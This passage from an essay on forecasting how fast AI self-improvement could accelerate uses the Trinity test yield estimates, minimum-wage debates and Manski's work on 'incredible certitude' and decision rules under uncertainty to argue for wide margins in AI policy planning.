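The bets are doubtful evidence of what people believed. Atomic Archive gives Oppenheimer's bet as 200 tons, while Science Musings (1992), which follows the historian Richard Rhodes, gives 300. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, says only that Ramsey "supposedly" bet on zero at one point. The laboratory's own estimate is a better record of expert opinion. On 10 July it still put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons, about a sixth of the actual yield. The laboratory had planned the test for yields between 100 and 10,000 tons, and the result was well above that range.

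Kistiakowsky later said he bet low because he had no confidence in the physicists' calculations of the yield, though he was sure that the explosives his division had built to squeeze the plutonium would work. According to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the physicists trusted their own calculations but doubted the explosives.

The physicists did much better on coarser questions. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe, and later Emil Konopinski, calculated that it could not, and they were right even though nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion. Two days before the Trinity test, the laboratory detonated a copy of the device without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Bethe rechecked the data within hours and correctly concluded that the test would most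 likely succeed.

The physicist Emilio Segrè recalled asking his colleagues whether they were absolutely sure about the atmosphere, and worrying even after they said yes, because "you calculate everything, and then something happens that you never dreamed of".

Takeoff forecasters don't have a theory as good as nuclear physics. Their standard equation is only a curve that fits past data, and Ord's alternatives might fit about as well. The physicists had good reason to think their laws would hold inside a bomb, but nobody knows whether r, the returns to software research, will stay the same once AI does the research.

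In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that disputes over AI forecasts resemble those of a field that has not yet agreed on what counts as evidence. Language models drafted most of the report and people checked it. It repeats the claim that experts' AI forecasts look just like everyone else's, ten years after Grace traced that claim to a spreadsheet error. The report's point about the missing theory doesn't depend on that claim.

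Takeoff forecasters might get closer to the physicists' position by testing the parts separately, as Los Alamos did with its copy of the bomb. Ho and Whitfill have proposed one such test, which would give research teams different amounts of computing power. Takeoff forecasters should still expect larger errors than the Trinity scientists, who misjudged the size of the explosion by a factor of about six despite having an excellent theory and having tested the parts.

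### Whether the minimum wage is a fair example

Wilkinson chose the minimum wage to show how little experts can predict, but its effects may be unusually hard to predict. People keep arguing about it partly because its effect on jobs is close to zero and hard to measure. Hardly anyone asks economists about a minimum wage of $500 an hour, because they would all give the same answer.

Suppose economists correctly predict the direction of the effect for 90 out of 100 possible policies. For 80 of the 100, the direction is so obvious that nobody debates it. Newspapers cover the debates over the other 20, and economists are right about 10 of those. Anyone who judged economists by their public debates would conclude that their predictions were no better than a coin toss.

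This defence helps economists more than takeoff forecasters. It shows that failures on the minimum wage are weak evidence against expert prediction in general, but takeoff speed is also contested. If experts do badly on questions that remain contested after years of argument, we should expect them to do badly on takeoff speed. Points on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that AI will be more capable in five years than it is now, may be much easier to predict.

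### Not knowing how wrong one is

The commenter's argument is more convincing if it is about feedback rather than the number of studies. Economists who forecast the effects of a minimum-wage rise eventually get estimates of what happened. These estimates are slow and disputed, but they were good enough to show that a forecast loss of 910,000 German jobs was far too high. Economists can use such results to correct their next forecast and decide how wide its range should be. Experts on takeoff can't do this, so they may be badly wrong without having had a chance to find out.

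Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to vague ones about the distant future. A forecaster could predict next year's test scores very well and still give far too narrow a range for takeoff. There is also no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject should get more weight than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, a forecast of steady progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as a plan. Gordon Moore said it became more or less self-fulfilling because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. The opposite could happen with AI. If a warning of a fast takeoff persuades governments to slow AI down, the forecaster will look wrong even if takeoff would otherwise have been fast.

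Lack of feedback is a reason for experts to be less certain about how long takeoff will last, but it doesn't favour a slow takeoff over a fast one. Suppose one expert's median forecast is 2 years and another's is 20, each with an SD of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. The first expert gives about a 1 in 2,300 chance that takeoff will last more than 20 years, and the second gives the same chance that it will last less than 2. If lack of feedback persuades both to widen the SD to 0.7 while keeping their medians, each of these chances rises to about 1 in 13.

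Economies have never grown as fast as a fast takeoff would require, which gives some support to people who treat a slow takeoff as the default when nobody knows what will happen. But AI has never done most AI research either, so they are also predicting beyond past experience. Wilkinson made the same objection to both libertarian and socialist utopias, because neither side had seen its preferred system at work.

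### False precision

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised experts who make exact predictions from weak assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude" (*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, 2011). *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) lists several forms of it. In "dueling certitudes", experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. In "wishful extrapolation", they apply past results to new cases on assumptions they can't defend. Manski thinks researchers are tempted to claim too much certainty because science rewards strong, novel findings and the public wants simple answers.

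Estimates of r, which determines whether progress would keep accelerating, show how easily different assumptions can produce duelling certitudes from the same data. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4, and Ho and Whitfill's for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2. If we assume that r is the same in both fields and treat the ranges as firm limits, r must be between 1.1 and 2.4. That is above 1, so progress would accelerate. If we also assume that scarce computing power divides r by three, as in one version of Ho and Whitfill's analysis, the range becomes 0.37 to 0.8 and progress would slow down.

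Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. If we neither assume that r is the same in both fields nor decide whether computing power matters, we can only say that r is between about 0.27 and 3.2.

More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range much. Manski distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks as a sample grows from uncertainty that would remain even with an unlimited sample. Suppose researchers ask 100 cafés whether they cut jobs after a minimum-wage rise, and 80 reply, 8 of them saying yes. If we know nothing about the other 20, the true share is between 8 and 28 percent. With a million cafés and the same rate of reply, the range would still be 20 percentage points wide. Likewise, another decade of data on human researchers would give a more precise estimate of their r, but wouldn't show whether it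 applies to AI.

Climate scientists face a similar problem, since several dozen groups run their own models and past data don't show which is best. They usually average the models' predictions, which reduces error partly because of algebra that applies to any group of forecasts. Manski and two co-authors instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for a policy that would not be too costly whichever model was right.

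### Choosing under wide uncertainty

Suppose a government can wait, prepare (for example, by building up its ability to test AI systems) or restrict AI heavily. The losses below are invented.

| Choice | Loss if takeoff is fast | Loss if takeoff is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Restrict AI heavily | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The regret of a choice is how much more it loses than the best choice would have. If takeoff is fast, waiting has a regret of 70, because it loses 100 and restricting AI would have lost 30.

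Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Under the maximin rule, the government would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which here is to restrict AI, with a worst loss of 40. Under the minimax-regret rule, which Manski has applied to medicine and climate policy, it would prepare, because that option has the smallest maximum regret. An older rule is to minimise the average loss, weighted by probability. Preparing is then best if the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 9 and 64 percent, so a government that accepted these loss estimates could act sensibly on a very rough forecast.

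The result depends heavily on how much loss preparation causes. If preparing caused a loss of 30 in a slow takeoff instead of 5, it would still have the smallest maximum regret but would no longer have the lowest average loss at any probability. Sarma and colleagues warn that these losses are easy to overlook. Bad rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never made. They also point out that the danger of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending.

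A funder can divide its money between options. Suppose quick safety measures would do between 2 and 6 units of good per dollar, and long-term research between 0 and 10. Under maximin, the funder would put everything into the quick measures, because their worst result is better. Research could do up to 8 units more per dollar than the quick measures, or up to 6 fewer, so under Manski's formula for minimising the largest regret, the funder would put 8 ÷ (8 + 6), or 57 percent, into research.

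All these rules require someone to list the possible outcomes first, so they don't protect against the kind of surprise Segrè feared. Leaving a wide margin helps. At Trinity, the most probable yield was forecast to be 4,000 tons, but the safety plans allowed for 20,000, and the army stationed 160 soldiers nearby with enough vehicles to evacuate local ranches and towns. The actual yield was slightly more than 20,000 tons, but planning for 20,000 was still much safer than planning for 4,000.

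Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could do the same for a fast takeoff. Some measures would be useful at any speed, such as hiring people who understand AI and setting up forums for international cooperation. For measures that make sense only if takeoff is fast, governments should state that assumption and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

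One suggested trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, would need a much more precise definition. OpenAI's published success rates, for example, cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that triggers should set off automatic responses, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little.

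### The cost of waiting for direct evidence

A legislature that is unsure about a minimum wage can raise it in steps, study the results and stop if jobs disappear. If it makes a mistake, it can still learn from other states and later years. But takeoff may happen only once, and there will be no direct evidence about its speed until it has begun.

In the earlier example, AI does all the research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. If r is 1.2, software is 16 times as efficient after about ten months, which is four doublings. If r is 0.8, it is only about seven times as efficient. A government could probably tell the two paths apart by then, but ten doublings take only 19 months on the faster path, so more than half of that time would already have passed.

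Some responses also take years to set up. Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait to see how AI affects jobs before deciding how much help workers need, but must build the systems for delivering it beforehand, such as better unemployment insurance and retraining.

Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development costs little compared with most of these measures. AI companies are best placed to do it, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the results unless their rivals do too. Starting early would also make later measurements more useful, because researchers who study a takeoff will need a record of AI development from before it began, just as economists who study a minimum-wage rise need to know how employment was changing beforehand.
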